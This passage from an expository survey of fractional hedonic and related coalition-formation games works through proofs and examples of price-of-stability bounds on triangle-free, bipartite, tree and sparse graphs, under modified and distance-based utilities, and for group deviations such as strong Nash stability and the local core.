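Now take an optimal coalition $C$ with $m$ friendships, and write $g(u)$ for agent $u$'s share. Add up the shares of the two friends over all $m$ friendships. The total is at least $7m/9$. Each agent's share appears once for each of its friends in $C$, which is fewer than $|C|$ times, so

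$$\frac79\,m\ \le\ |C|\sum_{u\in C}g(u).$$

The welfare of $C$ is $2m/|C|$, which is therefore at most 18/7 times the total share of its members. Summing over all optimal coalitions gives the bound for the whole partition. (Bilò and colleagues compare the terms of a longer inequality one by one, but the same two cases determine the result.)

They show that the same algorithm achieves a better factor of 2 on bipartite graphs. The proof uses a smallest vertex cover, which is a smallest set of agents that includes at least one agent from every pair of friends. Suppose a coalition in an optimal partition contains $p$ agents from this cover and $q$ other agents. The others aren't friends with each other, so the coalition has at most $pq+p^2/2$ friendships, and its welfare is less than $2p$ (or 0 if $p=0$). Summing over the coalitions shows that the optimal welfare is less than twice the size of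 the cover.

By König's theorem, a smallest vertex cover in a bipartite graph has as many agents as a maximum matching has pairs. The algorithm makes one star from each of these pairs, and each star has welfare at least 1. So the total welfare of the stars is at least the size of the cover, and more than half of the optimum.

König's theorem fails on some other triangle-free graphs. In a ring of five agents, for example, a maximum matching has two pairs but a cover needs three agents. But a factor of 2 holds for these graphs as well, because one can count friendships directly from the matching. Suppose an optimal coalition has $c$ agents and its maximum matching has $k$ pairs. The $2k$ matched agents have at most $k^2$ friendships among themselves, by Turán's theorem that $m$ agents without triangles have at most $m^2/4$ friendships. Each of the $c-2k$ unmatched agents is friends with at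 most one member of each pair and with no other unmatched agent. The total is therefore at most

$$k^2+k(c-2k)=k(c-k),$$

and the welfare of the coalition is at most $2k(c-k)/c$, which is less than $2k$. The matchings of all the optimal coalitions together form a matching of the whole graph, so the optimal welfare is less than twice the size of the maximum matching. The algorithm's partition has at least half of that.

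So 2 is an upper bound for all triangle-free graphs, which improves on the earlier bound of 18/7. Researchers still use the older figure, and Hanaka, Ikeyama and Ono (2023) give it as 2.5714 in the summary of known results in *Maximizing Utilitarian and Egalitarian Welfare of Fractional Hedonic Games on Tree-like Graphs*.

In terms of the three-part argument from earlier, the starting partition has more than half the optimal welfare, so $a=2$. The moves never reduce welfare, so $b=1$. Their purpose is to make the partition stable, and this bound doesn't count any welfare they add.

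A factor of 2 was already achievable without requiring stability. Casel and Cazals (2021), in *Dense Graph Partitioning on sparse and dense graphs*, study the equivalent problem of dividing a graph into parts with as many edges per node as possible. They point out that an earlier method finds a partition with at least half of the optimal welfare in polynomial time on every unweighted graph, but this partition isn't guaranteed to be stable.

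### Bipartite graphs: at most three percent

The factor of 2 is far from the true price of stability on bipartite graphs. Bilò and colleagues prove that it is at most

$$6(3-2\sqrt2)\approx1.0294,$$

so some stable partition always has at least 97% of the optimal welfare. This time they start from the social optimum, break each of its coalitions into stars, and then improve the stars until they are stable.

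The first step loses some welfare in a coalition of two bakers and three millers where every baker is friends with every miller. This coalition has six friendships and a welfare of 12/5 = 2.4. The best way to divide it into stars is a pair and a star with three members, which have a total welfare of 1 + 4/3 ≈ 2.33. If the third miller could be split equally between the two bakers, each baker would have 1.5 millers. A star with $x$ leaves has a welfare of $2x/(x+1)$, which is 1.2 for $x=1.5$, so the two fractional stars would have a total welfare of exactly 2.4, and the loss is therefore entirely due to assigning each miller to a single star.

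The general proof follows this example. It has three stages.

**Fractional stars.** In each optimal coalition, the members of a smallest vertex cover are the centres, and every other agent is a leaf that can be split among the centres it is friends with. Each centre and its pieces of leaves form a fractional star, and the leaves are split so that the stars' total welfare is as high as possible. In this split, no leaf of a larger star is friends with the centre of a smaller one, because a smaller star gains more from an additional piece of a leaf, so moving a small piece there would raise welfare. This limits how many friendships the coalition can have, and Bilò and colleagues use the limit to prove that the coalition's welfare is no higher than that of its fractional stars.

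**Rounding.** Next, the leaves have to become whole again. Bilò and colleagues treat the assignment of leaves to centres as a flow through a network. If the bounds on such a flow are whole numbers and a fractional flow satisfies them, a whole-number flow does so too. So a centre that had $x$ leaves can get either $x$ rounded down or $x$ rounded up. For $x$ between 1 and 2, the fractional welfare divided by the rounded welfare is

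$$\frac{6x}{(x+1)(x+2)}.$$

This is highest at $x=\sqrt2$, where it equals $6(3-2\sqrt2)$. For $x$ between 2 and 3 the ratio is at most about 1.009, and it is smaller for larger stars.

**Stability.** The rounded stars may not be stable. Bilò and colleagues repeat three kinds of changes for as long as any of them is possible:

- A leaf moves to a friend who is the centre of a star with at least two fewer leaves.
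- Two friends who are both leaves, in stars with at least two leaves each, leave to form a pair.
- A leaf of a star with at least three leaves joins a friend who is in a pair.

Each change raises welfare, so the process ends. The final partition consists of stars, and a case check like the one for the algorithm shows that it is Nash stable. Any loss therefore occurs in the rounding. In the second kind of change, two agents move together, and it may be that neither would want to move alone at that point, but as in the proof about internet exchange points, only the final partition has to be stable.

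The true value lies between this bound and the 400/399 of the ten-agent example. The 2015 paper announced a lower bound of 1.003 but left out the proof. A proof that uses only stars can't give an upper bound below 35/34, or about 1.0294. An example with five bakers and seven millers, where every baker is friends with every miller, shows why. Casel and Cazals show that the grand coalition is the only optimum in such a game when the two numbers have no common factor. Its welfare here is 35/6, while the best division into stars has three pairs and two stars of three, for a welfare of 17/3. But the grand coalition is also stable, so the price of stability in this game is 1. Proving an upper bound below 35/34 would therefore require using stable coalitions that aren't stars.

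The proof doesn't give a fast algorithm either, because it starts from an optimum. Casel and Cazals prove that finding an optimum is NP-hard even on bipartite graphs in which every agent is friends with at least a constant fraction of the others. For bipartite graphs in general, the fast method above guarantees only the factor of 2.

### Trees

If an optimal partition consists of stars, requiring stability loses no welfare. The partition must already be stable, because the last stage of the bipartite proof could change it only by raising its welfare, which is impossible for an optimum. In 2015, Bilò and colleagues proved for all triangle-free graphs that a partition with the highest welfare among the partitions into stars is always Nash stable.

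On trees, which are connected graphs without any cycles, every optimum consists of stars. A coalition of $q$ agents in a tree has at most $q-1$ friendships, so its welfare is at most $2-2/q$, the same as that of a star of $q$ agents. Suppose an optimal coalition is connected but isn't a star. Then it contains two friends who each have another friend in the coalition. Ending the coalition at the link between these two divides it into groups of $a$ and $b$ agents, with $a,b\ge2$, and changes welfare by

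$$2\left(1-\frac1a-\frac1b+\frac1{a+b}\right).$$

Because $1/a+1/b$ is at most 1, this is positive, so the coalition isn't optimal. For example, four agents in a row have a welfare of 1.5 as one coalition and 2 as two pairs. An optimum also never leaves an agent alone if it has a friend, since adding it to the friend's coalition would raise welfare. So every social optimum on a tree is Nash stable, and the price of stability is 1.

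Bilò and colleagues also show how to find an optimum on a tree in polynomial time. They pick any agent as the root and work towards it from the ends of the branches. An agent becomes a centre if at least one of the agents directly below it is a leaf, and a leaf otherwise. In a row of five agents with the root at one end, this makes the second and fourth agents centres. The algorithm then assigns each leaf to a centre. If adding a leaf makes a star too large, the algorithm moves a leaf from that star to a smaller neighbouring one, and may then move a leaf on from there, until no such transfer would raise welfare.

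### Graphs with no cycle shorter than five

Kaklamanis and colleagues prove that the price of stability is 1 not only for trees but for all unweighted graphs without cycles of three or four agents. In such a graph, two agents never have more than one friend in common. This rules out coalitions like the two bakers and three millers, whose cycles of four give them more welfare than any division into stars.

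Kaklamanis and colleagues take an optimal coalition that isn't a star and split off a pair of friends, or divide the coalition into several small trees if the pair has many friends among the other members. They assume in their calculation that the rest of the coalition is connected, but it isn't always. For example, in a ring of five agents who each have one additional friend, removing two neighbours from the ring leaves their additional friends isolated. The result still holds, and the matching gives another way to prove it.

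Suppose an optimal coalition has $c$ agents and a maximum matching of $k$ pairs. If $k=1$, the coalition is already a star. If $k\ge2$, the first two steps of the algorithm divide it into $k$ stars. To show that this loses no welfare, we consider two cases.

The case $c\le k^2+1$ follows from Dutton and Brigham's theorem that $c$ agents without cycles of length three or four have at most $\tfrac12c\sqrt{c-1}$ friendships. The coalition's welfare is therefore at most $\sqrt{c-1}\le k$, while the $k$ stars have welfare at least 1 each.

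If $c\ge k^2+2$, most agents in a large coalition are unmatched, and they have few friends. Only one member of each matched pair can have unmatched friends, as in the second step of the algorithm. An unmatched agent with $d$ friends connects $d(d-1)/2$ pairs of these $k$ members, and no other unmatched agent can connect the same pair, because that would make a cycle of four. Since $d-1\le d(d-1)/2$ for every $d\ge1$, the unmatched agents have at most $(c-2k)+k(k-1)/2$ friendships in total. The matched agents have at most $k^2$ among themselves, as before. The welfare of the coalition is then at most

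$$2+\frac{3k^2-5k}{c}\ \le\ 2+\frac{3k^2-5k}{k^2+2},$$

which is less than $k+\tfrac12$ for every $k\ge2$. The $k$ stars have at least $k+\tfrac12$, even if all but one of them are pairs.

Some optimum therefore consists only of stars, and it is Nash stable by the 2015 result. The condition on cycles can't be relaxed to allow cycles of length four, because the ten-agent game with a ratio of 400/399 has no triangles.

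This argument turns any optimum into a stable one, but it requires finding an optimum first. Hanaka and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for finding one on unweighted graphs of bounded treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. If such a graph also has no cycle shorter than five, computing an optimum and then dividing each coalition into stars produces a stable optimum in polynomial time.

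But an optimum that can be computed may still be unstable. Hanaka and colleagues also solve the problem for block graphs, which consist of cliques arranged like a tree, with any two sharing at most one agent. They show that every such graph has an optimum made up only of cliques and stars. The clique with pendant friends from the last section is a block graph, yet its price of stability approaches 2.

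### Known bounds for unweighted fractional games

The bounds below are for Nash stability. The last column gives the best guarantee among the polynomial-time methods discussed so far.

| Graph class | Lower bound on the price of stability | Upper bound | Stable partition that one can find quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graphs | 2.22 | $n-1$ | The grand coalition, within a factor of $n-1$ |
| No triangles | 400/399 ≈ 1.0025 | 2 (18/7 in the literature) | Within a factor of 2 |
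| Bipartite | 400/399 ≈ 1.0025 | 1.0294 | Within a factor of 2 |
| No cycle shorter than five | 1 | 1 | Within a factor of 2, or optimal if treewidth is bounded |
| Trees | 1 | 1 | Optimal |

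## Averages over the other members and distance-based utilities

In an unweighted fractional game, two friends who pair up get only 1/2 each, so both still have a reason to seek a larger group of friends. In a modified fractional game, agents average over the *other* members only, so each member of the pair gets 1, and no partition can give anyone more. In the eight-agent example of a clique with pendant friends, the only stable partition under fractional utilities is the grand coalition, which has 81% of the optimal welfare. Under modified fractional utilities, the four pairs that were optimal in the fractional game give every agent 1, so nobody wants to move.

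Kaklamanis and colleagues prove that the price of stability is 1 on every unweighted graph, even though most graphs don't divide neatly into pairs. Their proof starts at a social optimum with a simple structure, so they first show that one exists.

### Splitting off pairs

A coalition with $k\ge4$ members and $m$ friendships has welfare $2m/(k-1)$. A member with no friends in the coalition can leave without lowering welfare, so we assume that every member has at least one. Let $a$ be a member with the fewest friends in the coalition, and let $b$ be any of these friends. Monaco and colleagues show that $a$ and $b$ can leave as a pair without lowering welfare.

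Write $\delta$ for the smallest number of friends that any member has and $\Delta$ for the largest. Then $a$ and $b$ together have at most $\delta+\Delta$ friends, and their departure doesn't lower total welfare if

$$(k-1)(k-2)-(k-1)(\delta+\Delta)+2m\ \ge\ 0.$$

The members' numbers of friends add up to $2m$, so $2m$ is at least $\Delta+(k-1)\delta$. The left side is therefore at least $(k-2)(k-1-\Delta)$, which can't be negative because nobody has more than $k-1$ friends.

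Repeating this step leaves only single agents, pairs and coalitions of three. A triangle has a welfare of 3, and a row of three has a welfare of 2, the same as a pair and a single agent together. The optimal welfare is therefore the largest number of agents that can be placed in separate pairs and triangles. An algorithm by Hell and Kirkpatrick finds such an arrangement in polynomial time, whereas finding an optimum in an unweighted fractional game is NP-hard.

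### Moving between stars at no cost

This optimum may not be stable, because it can leave agents on their own when they have friends in other coalitions. But letting them move does not lower welfare. In a star of $s$ agents, the centre gets 1 and each of the $s-1$ leaves gets $1/(s-1)$, so the star's welfare is 2 whatever its size.

The seven-agent example from the last section illustrates this. Agent $a$ is friends with $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$, and agent $f$ is friends with $e$ and $g$.

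| Step | Star sizes | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum: {a, b}, {f, g}, everyone else alone | 2, 2 | 4 |
| $e$, $c$ and $d$ join $a$, in that order | 2, 5 | 4 |
| $e$ moves to $f$ | 3, 4 | 4 |

With fractional utilities, the last move raised welfare from 2.6 to 2.83. When utilities are averages over the other members, the same move leaves welfare unchanged, because $e$ gains 1/4 and each of the three leaves that stay with $a$ gains 1/12, while $g$ loses 1/2.

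For the general proof, note that centres and members of pairs and triangles already have a utility of 1 and never move. The only possible movers are lone agents and leaves of stars with at least three members. At an optimum, such an agent can't be friends with

- another lone agent or leaf of this kind, because the two could form a pair worth 2 and the stars they left would still be worth 2 each;
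- a member of a triangle, because splitting the triangle would give two pairs worth 4 in place of a triangle worth 3;
- both members of a pair, because the three would form a triangle.

A mover can therefore only join the centre of a star or one member of a pair, and the result is again a star. Welfare stays the same, so the new partition is also an optimum and the same restrictions apply to the next move.

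No later move leaves anyone alone, so each lone agent makes at most one move while alone. A leaf gains by moving from a star of $s$ agents to one of $t$ agents only if $s\ge t+2$. Kaklamanis and colleagues list the star sizes from smallest to largest. Each such move by a leaf replaces $t$ and $s$ with $t+1$ and $s-1$, which raises the first entry that changes, so the moves must end. The final partition is optimal and Nash stable.

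The order of the moves doesn't matter in this argument. A coach who announces an optimum made up of single agents, pairs and triangles can let the agents do as they like afterwards, and total welfare will never fall. (Monaco and colleagues extend the result to deviations by groups, which a later section covers.)

From other starting partitions, best responses can cycle. Monaco and colleagues give an unweighted graph of eight agents in which twelve best responses lead back to the starting partition. Stable partitions can also have low welfare. On a path with an even number $n$ of agents, the grand coalition is stable and has a welfare of 2, whereas the partition into neighbouring pairs has a welfare of $n$.

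### Weighted games: one heavy edge again

The result doesn't extend to weighted graphs. In the earlier ten-agent star, the centre has one edge of weight 100 and eight of weight 1. The grand coalition is still the only Nash stable partition under the modified formula, since every light agent joins whichever coalition contains the centre. Its welfare is 24, while the heavy pair alone has a welfare of 200. The ratio is 8.3, compared with 4.6 under the fractional formula. The first light agent to join the pair cuts welfare from 200 to 101 because it doubles the divisor from 1 to 2, whereas in the fractional game the divisor rises only from 2 to 3.

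For $n$ agents and a heavy edge of weight $W$, the price of stability is

$$\frac{W(n-1)}{W+n-2},$$

which tends to $n-1$ as $W$ grows. No game with non-negative weights can have a higher ratio, because the price of anarchy is at most $n-1$, as in fractional games. The modified formula thus removes the cost of stability on unweighted graphs but roughly doubles it on this weighted star.

The loss comes from changes in coalition size. If agents can only swap places, and do so when both gain, the divisors stay fixed and the argument for symmetric additively separable games applies, so each swap raises total welfare by twice the two agents' combined gain. De la Haye and colleagues use welfare as a potential in this way to prove that, in modified fractional games with symmetric, non-negative values, every sequence of swaps ends. An optimum is therefore always swap stable.

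With negative weights, a Nash stable partition may not exist. In the earlier four-agent chase, $p$ gets utility 11/2 in a coalition with the hanger-on and one rival, but leaves to join the other rival, with whom it gets 10.

### The welfare of the worst-off agent

Total welfare can be high even when some agents get almost nothing, as the leaves of a large star do. Monaco, Moscardelli and Velaj (2019), in *On the Performance of Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games*, therefore measure egalitarian welfare, the utility of the worst-off agent. Both ratios are defined as before, with egalitarian welfare replacing the sum of utilities.

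The price of anarchy is then exactly $n-1$ in the worst case, even on unweighted paths. In the grand coalition of a path, the two end agents get $1/(n-1)$ each, whereas every agent gets 1 when the path is split into neighbouring pairs.

The price of stability also reaches $n-1$ on weighted trees. In an example with six agents, a hub has edges of weight 6 to agents $a$, $b$ and $c$, and edges of weight 1 connect $b$ to $b'$ and $c$ to $c'$.

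| Agent | Utility in the pairs {hub, a}, {b, b′}, {c, c′} | Utility in the grand coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 6 | 3.6 |
| $a$ | 6 | 1.2 |
| $b$, $c$ (each) | 1 | 1.4 |
| $b'$, $c'$ (each) | 1 | 0.2 |

Agents $b$ and $c$ each get at most 1 in a coalition without the hub and at least 6/5 in any coalition with it, so they join the hub in every stable partition. Agent $a$ also joins, and the two partners then join because they have no other friends, so the grand coalition is the only stable partition. The lowest utility falls from 1 to 1/5, a factor of $n-1=5$, while total welfare only halves, from 16 to 8.

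On unweighted bipartite graphs the egalitarian price of stability is 1. Monaco and colleagues first break each coalition of an egalitarian optimum into stars in which every agent gets at least as much as before. In a coalition of $c$ members, each agent on one side joins a friend on the other side, and moves to another friend if that friend has fewer companions. If an agent $x$ has $d$ friends in the coalition, these friends head $d$ different groups, which together contain at most $c-1$ agents besides $x$. One of the groups therefore has at most $(c-1)/d$ agents besides $x$, so once nobody wants to move, $x$ gets at least $d/(c-1)$, which is what $x$ had in the original coalition.

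Some agents on the other side may have no partner. Where possible, the algorithm gives such an agent a partner by shifting agents along a chain of friendships ending at a star that can lose a leaf. Agents still without a partner join friends on the opposite side.

The second part of the proof makes the stars stable. If two leaves of stars with at least three members are friends, they leave to form a pair. Otherwise, a leaf that would gain moves to a smaller star. This move lowers the utilities of the smaller star's leaves, but they stay above the mover's old utility. The list of all utilities, sorted from lowest to highest, therefore improves at every step, as in the proof for fractional games on triangle-free graphs. The lowest utility never falls, so the final partition is also an egalitarian optimum.

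Monaco and colleagues also prove a ratio of 1 for unweighted graphs in which nobody has more than two friends. They leave all other unweighted graphs open and suggest starting with triangle-free graphs.

### Counting friends of friends

So far an agent on an unweighted graph has got nothing from anyone but its direct friends. In a social distance game, which Brânzei and Larson introduced, a friend of a friend counts for half, an agent three steps away for a third, and so on:

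$$u_i(C)=\frac1{|C|}\sum_{j\in C\setminus\{i\}}\frac1{d_C(i,j)},$$

where $d_C(i,j)$ is the number of steps from $i$ to $j$ along friendships between members of $C$. An agent with no such route to $i$ adds nothing. The value of one agent to another now depends on who else is present. If $a$ and $c$ have only $b$ as a friend, they are worth nothing to each other until $b$ joins them, after which each gets (1 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2.

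*On Non-Cooperativeness in Social Distance Games* (Balliu, Flammini and colleagues, 2019) studies Nash stability in these games. The grand coalition is always stable, so the price of stability is well defined. Finding the best stable partition is NP-hard, and the price of anarchy grows linearly with $n$.

Best responses can also cycle, by much the same mechanism as in the 43-agent fractional game. In this example, two hubs each have ten private friends and share 15 common friends. The first hub leaves its private friends for the common ones, which raises its utility from 10/11 to 15/16. The second hub follows, which raises its utility slightly, from 10/11 to 31/34. Five private friends of each hub then join them. The first hub counts the other hub at 1/2 and the other hub's followers at 1/3 each, but its utility still falls to 133/162, or about 0.82. It returns to its five remaining private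 friends for a utility of 5/6, the second hub does the same, and the ten followers rejoin their hubs.

### From 6/5 to 2

Balliu and colleagues also found games in which every stable partition is worse than the optimum. In one, an agent $x$ is friends with every member of a clique of $\nu+1$ agents and with $\nu$ other agents who have no other friends. If the clique and the star around $x$ form separate coalitions, $x$ has utility $\nu/(\nu+1)$. It gets more, $(\nu+1)/(\nu+2)$, by joining the clique. Its $\nu$ friends from the star then follow, and the grand coalition is the only stable partition.

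The leaves get exactly 1/2 both before and after. The clique members drop from nearly 1 to about 3/4 because half of the coalition is now two steps away. For large $\nu$, welfare drops from about $\tfrac32\nu$ to $\tfrac54\nu$, a ratio of 6/5.

Kaklamanis and colleagues raised this lower bound to 2 by connecting many cliques through a single one. For an even number $\alpha$, their graph has

- $\alpha/2$ cliques of $\alpha$ agents each, where the members of the first clique are friends with everyone in the other cliques,
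- $\alpha$ connecting agents, who are friends with every member of the first clique,
- $\alpha$ pendants, one for each connecting agent.

If the cliques stay mostly apart, almost everyone has a utility close to 1. Each connecting agent has to share a coalition with its pendant, so it gets at most 1/2 without the first clique and more than 1/2 by joining it. Once the connecting agents and their pendants are there, members of the first clique get at most $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ as long as one of the other cliques is missing. They would get at least $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ by moving to the missing clique, so no clique can stay outside. In the resulting grand coalition, most pairs of agents are two steps apart and the average utility is close to 1/2. With $\alpha=100$, which takes 5,200 agents, the ratio is already about 1.86.

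The price of stability can exceed 2 only if some agents in the graph are more than two steps apart. If every two agents are at most $D$ steps apart, each agent gets at least $(n-1)/(Dn)$ in the grand coalition, and no agent gets more than $(n-1)/n$ in any coalition. Since the grand coalition is stable, the price of stability is at most $D$. Kaklamanis and colleagues conjecture that a constant bound holds for all graphs, as they do for fractional games, but neither conjecture has a proof.

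### Sparse graphs and trees

Short cycles matter here as well. Balliu and colleagues give a graph without triangles in which the ratio is 169/160, or about 1.056. Each of five agents is friends with each of five others, and an agent $x$ is friends with the second five and with two pendants, agents whose only friend is $x$. The best arrangement puts $x$ and its pendants in one coalition and the other ten agents in another, but $x$ can raise its utility from 2/3 to 15/22 by joining the ten.

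Good stable partitions are easy to find in graphs without cycles of length three or four, because every partition into stars of at least two agents is Nash stable and has welfare at least $n/2$. In each star, the leaves get exactly 1/2 and the centre gets at least 1/2. No agent has more than one friend in any other star. An agent with only one friend in a coalition gets at most 1/2 there, because everyone else is at least two steps away, so no agent gains by moving to another star.

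To bound the optimum, Balliu and colleagues count everyone who isn't a friend as being two steps away, and use Dutton and Brigham's limit on the number of friendships. A coalition of $q$ agents then has a welfare of at most

$$\frac{q-1+\sqrt{q-1}}{2}.$$

Compared with the $q/2$ that stars guarantee, this is highest for $q$ near 7, and the price of stability is at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{\sqrt2}\approx1.207$.

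On trees, Kaklamanis and colleagues prove that the ratio is 1. They first show that some optimum consists only of stars and rows of four agents. A row of four has a welfare of 13/6, slightly more than the 2 of two pairs, so an optimum may need it. The two inner agents get 5/8 each and have no reason to leave, since joining any other coalition of this optimum would give them at most 1/2. The end agents get only 11/24, or about 0.458, and may want to move:

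| Friend that the end agent joins | New utility |
|---|---|
| Centre of a star, or a member of a pair | 1/2 |
| Inner agent of another row of four | 7/15 ≈ 0.467 |
| Leaf of a star with at least three agents | at most 11/24 |
| End agent of another row of four | 5/12 ≈ 0.417 |

At an optimum, no end agent can move to a star of $t$ agents, because the move would leave a star of three behind and raise total welfare by $1/(t(t+1))$. The only other possible move is to an inner agent of another row. This raises the mover's utility by 1/120 and leaves total welfare at 13/3, but the coalition it creates is neither a star nor a row.

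The proof therefore rearranges the eight agents into stars of two, three and three, whose total welfare is also 13/3. The agents wouldn't do this by themselves, because after the move one agent in the enlarged coalition has a utility of 3/5 and would get only 1/2 in a pair. Each such rearrangement removes two rows of four and creates none, so after finitely many rearrangements the optimum is stable.

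### Distance with the modified divisor

Kaklamanis and colleagues also consider social distance games that divide by the number of other members. A star of $s$ agents shows how the four formulas differ:

| Utility | Centre | Each leaf | Welfare of the star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional | $\frac{s-1}{s}$ | $\frac1s$ | $2-\frac2s$ |
| Modified fractional | 1 | $\frac1{s-1}$ | 2 |
| Social distance | $\frac{s-1}{s}$ | $\frac12$ | $\frac{s+1}{2}-\frac1s$ |
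| Modified social distance | 1 | $\frac{s}{2(s-1)}$ | $1+\frac s2$ |

With the last formula, $m$ stars that cover $n$ agents have a total welfare of $m+n/2$, however the leaves are distributed. Leaves prefer smaller stars and, as before, moving to one does not change total welfare. Some optimum consists of triangles, stars and agents with no friends, so the leaf moves from the modified fractional proof turn it into a stable optimum. The price of stability is therefore 1 on every graph. With the ordinary divisor, the worst-case price of stability is at least 2.

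### Agents as points in space

In a hedonic clustering game, agents are points in a metric space, and each wants to be close to others. The motivating example in *Hedonic Clustering Games* (Feldman, Lewin-Eytan and Naor, 2014) is wireless sensors that send data to the centre of their cluster and use less battery power if the centre is near.

In Feldman and colleagues' first model, there are at most $k$ clusters, and each agent's cost is its distance to the centre of its cluster. The centre is the member with the lowest total distance to the others, and social cost is the sum of the agents' costs. A newcomer can shift the centre, so a stable partition may not exist, as they show with an example of nine points and two clusters. Ties between possible centres can also cause problems, so they keep the current centre until another member has a strictly lower total distance. Strictly speaking, the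 game is then no longer hedonic, because costs can depend on past moves.

Stability returns if a mover's cost also includes a penalty equal to the distance by which its arrival shifts the centre of the cluster it joins. By the triangle inequality, its distance to the new centre plus this penalty is at least its distance to the old centre, so it moves only if the old centre is closer than the centre of its current cluster. Such a move lowers social cost with all centres held in place, and recalculating the centres cannot raise it. Social cost therefore falls with every best response, so the optimum is stable and the price of stability is 1.

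Without penalties, the price of stability is still 1 if the points lie on a line or a tree. On a line, every sequence of best responses ends, but on a tree the existence proof needs a carefully chosen order of moves. The price of anarchy is unbounded even for three points on a line at 0, 1 and a large $M$. The clusters {0} and {1, M} are stable at a cost of $M-1$, whereas {0, 1} and {M} cost 1. Feldman and colleagues obtain similar results when the centre minimises the largest distance in its cluster and social cost is the largest such distance. For trees, they then have to let centres lie anywhere along an edge.

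Their second model, correlation clustering, has no centres and no limit on the number of clusters. Distances $d(u,v)$ lie between 0 and 1, and each agent $u$ has a weight $w_u$ that measures its influence on others. Each other agent $u$ adds $w_u\,d(u,v)$ to agent $v$'s disutility if they share a cluster and $w_u(1-d(u,v))$ if they don't. Sharing a cluster with $u$ instead of being apart therefore lowers $v$'s disutility by $w_u(1-2d(u,v))$.

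If all weights are equal, $u$ saves the same amount as $v$, so the game works like a symmetric additively separable one and the price of stability is 1. With unequal weights, the price of stability can exceed 1. For example, let $A$, $B$ and $C$ have weights 3, 5 and 1, with distances of 0.475 between $A$ and $B$, 0.45 between $B$ and $C$, and 0.925 between $A$ and $C$. Agent $B$ saves 0.15 with $A$ and 0.1 with $C$, so it chooses $A$. But $A$ saves 0.25 with $B$, whereas $C$ would save 0.5 with $B$. The only stable partition is $\{A, B\}, \{C\}$, with a cost of 7.4. The optimum is $\{B, C\}, \{A\}$, with a cost of 7.2, so the price of stability is about 1.03.

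De la Haye and colleagues model runners as points on a line, each wanting to minimize its average distance to the other members of its group. The price of stability is 1 for swaps but exceeds 1 for moves by single runners. In one game with seven runners and two groups, the optimal partition is {1, 1, 1}, {4, 6, 8, 8}, where the runners' average distances sum to 28/3. The runner at 4 has an average distance of 10/3, which would fall to 3 if it joined the group at 1. After it moves, the sum is 10 and no runner wants to move again, so the price of stability in this game is at most 15/14.

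## Deviations by groups: strong Nash stability and the core

On a path of 100 agents with fractional utilities, the grand coalition is Nash stable only because agents must move one at a time. An agent in the middle gets 2/100 and would get 0 alone, but two neighbours who left together would get 1/2 each. Letting groups move rules out bad stable partitions like this one, which lowers the price of anarchy. It can also rule out good stable partitions, or even all of them.

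### When two friends can leave together

Bilò and colleagues prove that in an unweighted fractional game, every 2-strong Nash stable partition, from which no two agents can both gain by moving at the same time, has more than a quarter of the optimal welfare. In such a partition, two agents with utilities below 1/2 can't be friends, because they could leave as a pair and get 1/2 each. The agents with utilities of at least 1/2 therefore form a vertex cover. If there are $p$ of them, the partition has a welfare of at least $p/2$, and the optimal welfare is less than $2p$ by the counting argument used earlier for bipartite graphs, which works on every unweighted graph.

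Every 2-strong Nash stable partition is also Nash stable, so the Nash price of stability is below 4 in every unweighted game that has such a partition. This argument would solve the main open problem about fractional games if every unweighted game had one, but Bilò and colleagues found a graph of nine agents that has none. A hub $h$ is friends with everyone. Agents $a$, $b$ and $c$ are friends with one another, $d$ is friends with $c$, $e$ with $a$, and $f$ with $e$. Agents $x_1$ and $x_2$ are friends only with the hub.

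For example, start with $\{e,f\}$ as a pair and the other seven agents together. Five moves lead back to the same partition:

| Move | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ leave as a pair | 3/7 each | 1/2 each |
| $c$ joins them | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| $h$ and $d$ join them together | 3/4 and 1/4 | 4/5 and 2/5 |
| $x_1$ follows | 0 | 1/6 |
| $x_2$ follows | 0 | 1/7 |

In the third move, neither $h$ nor $d$ would gain by going alone. To show that no other partition is stable either, Bilò and colleagues first prove that nobody is alone in a Nash stable partition of this graph. That leaves at most four coalitions, and they find a move by one or two agents in every remaining case. (Groups that never stop moving still have an average welfare over time, which a later section discusses.)

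The proof above doesn't apply to this graph, but the graph is not a counterexample to a constant bound. Its grand coalition has 14 friendships and a welfare of 28/9, and the vertex cover $\{h,a,c,e\}$ keeps the optimum below 8, so the Nash price of stability is below 2.6. It is easy to find a partition that is stable against single agents, such as the grand coalition, or one that is stable against pairs who want to leave together, such as a maximum matching with everyone else alone. The difficulty is finding a partition that is stable against both.

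When edges are weighted, even a star may have no strongly Nash stable partition. In the earlier ten-agent star with one heavy edge, the grand coalition is the only Nash stable partition, but the centre and the leaf on the heavy edge would both gain by leaving together.

### Only cliques may leave

In the core, the only deviations are by groups that leave to form a new coalition. Even so, some unweighted fractional games have no core stable partition. In *Local Core Stability in Simple Symmetric Fractional Hedonic Games*, Carosi, Monaco and Moscardelli (2019) argue that the core is too strict for large populations, where people who don't know each other can hardly plan a joint departure. They therefore let a group leave only if it is a clique, meaning that all its members are friends with one another. A partition is in the local core if no clique would gain by leaving.

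A local core partition always exists, because every sequence of these deviations ends. To see why, let each agent's score be its current utility if it has moved at least once, and 0 otherwise. Once an agent has moved, it is always in a clique, since a clique that loses members is still a clique. When a clique of $t$ agents forms, each member gets $(t-1)/t$, and the only scores that can fall are those of agents in older cliques that lose a member. All members of a clique have the same utility, and the departing member gained by leaving, so these scores were already below $(t-1)/t$. Scores of $(t-1)/t$ or more therefore don't change, and the number of agents with a score of exactly $(t-1)/t$ rises. So if we list the scores from highest to lowest, the first entry that changes goes up. There are only finitely many such lists, so the deviations must end.

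This list has to start with the highest score, unlike the lists in the earlier proofs for stars, because the agents left behind can end up with nothing.

The local core price of anarchy is 4. The vertex-cover argument again gives the upper bound, because it uses only deviations by pairs of friends, and a pair of friends is a clique. For the lower bound, Carosi and colleagues attach $k$ pendants to each agent in a ring of four. If the ring splits into two pairs and all the pendants are alone, welfare is 2. The graph has no clique larger than a pair, and each ring agent already has the 1/2 that a pair would give it, so no clique gains by leaving. Splitting the graph into four stars, one around each ring agent, gives a welfare of $8k/(k+1)$. With 99 pendants per ring agent, this is 7.92, which is 3.96 times the welfare of the first partition.

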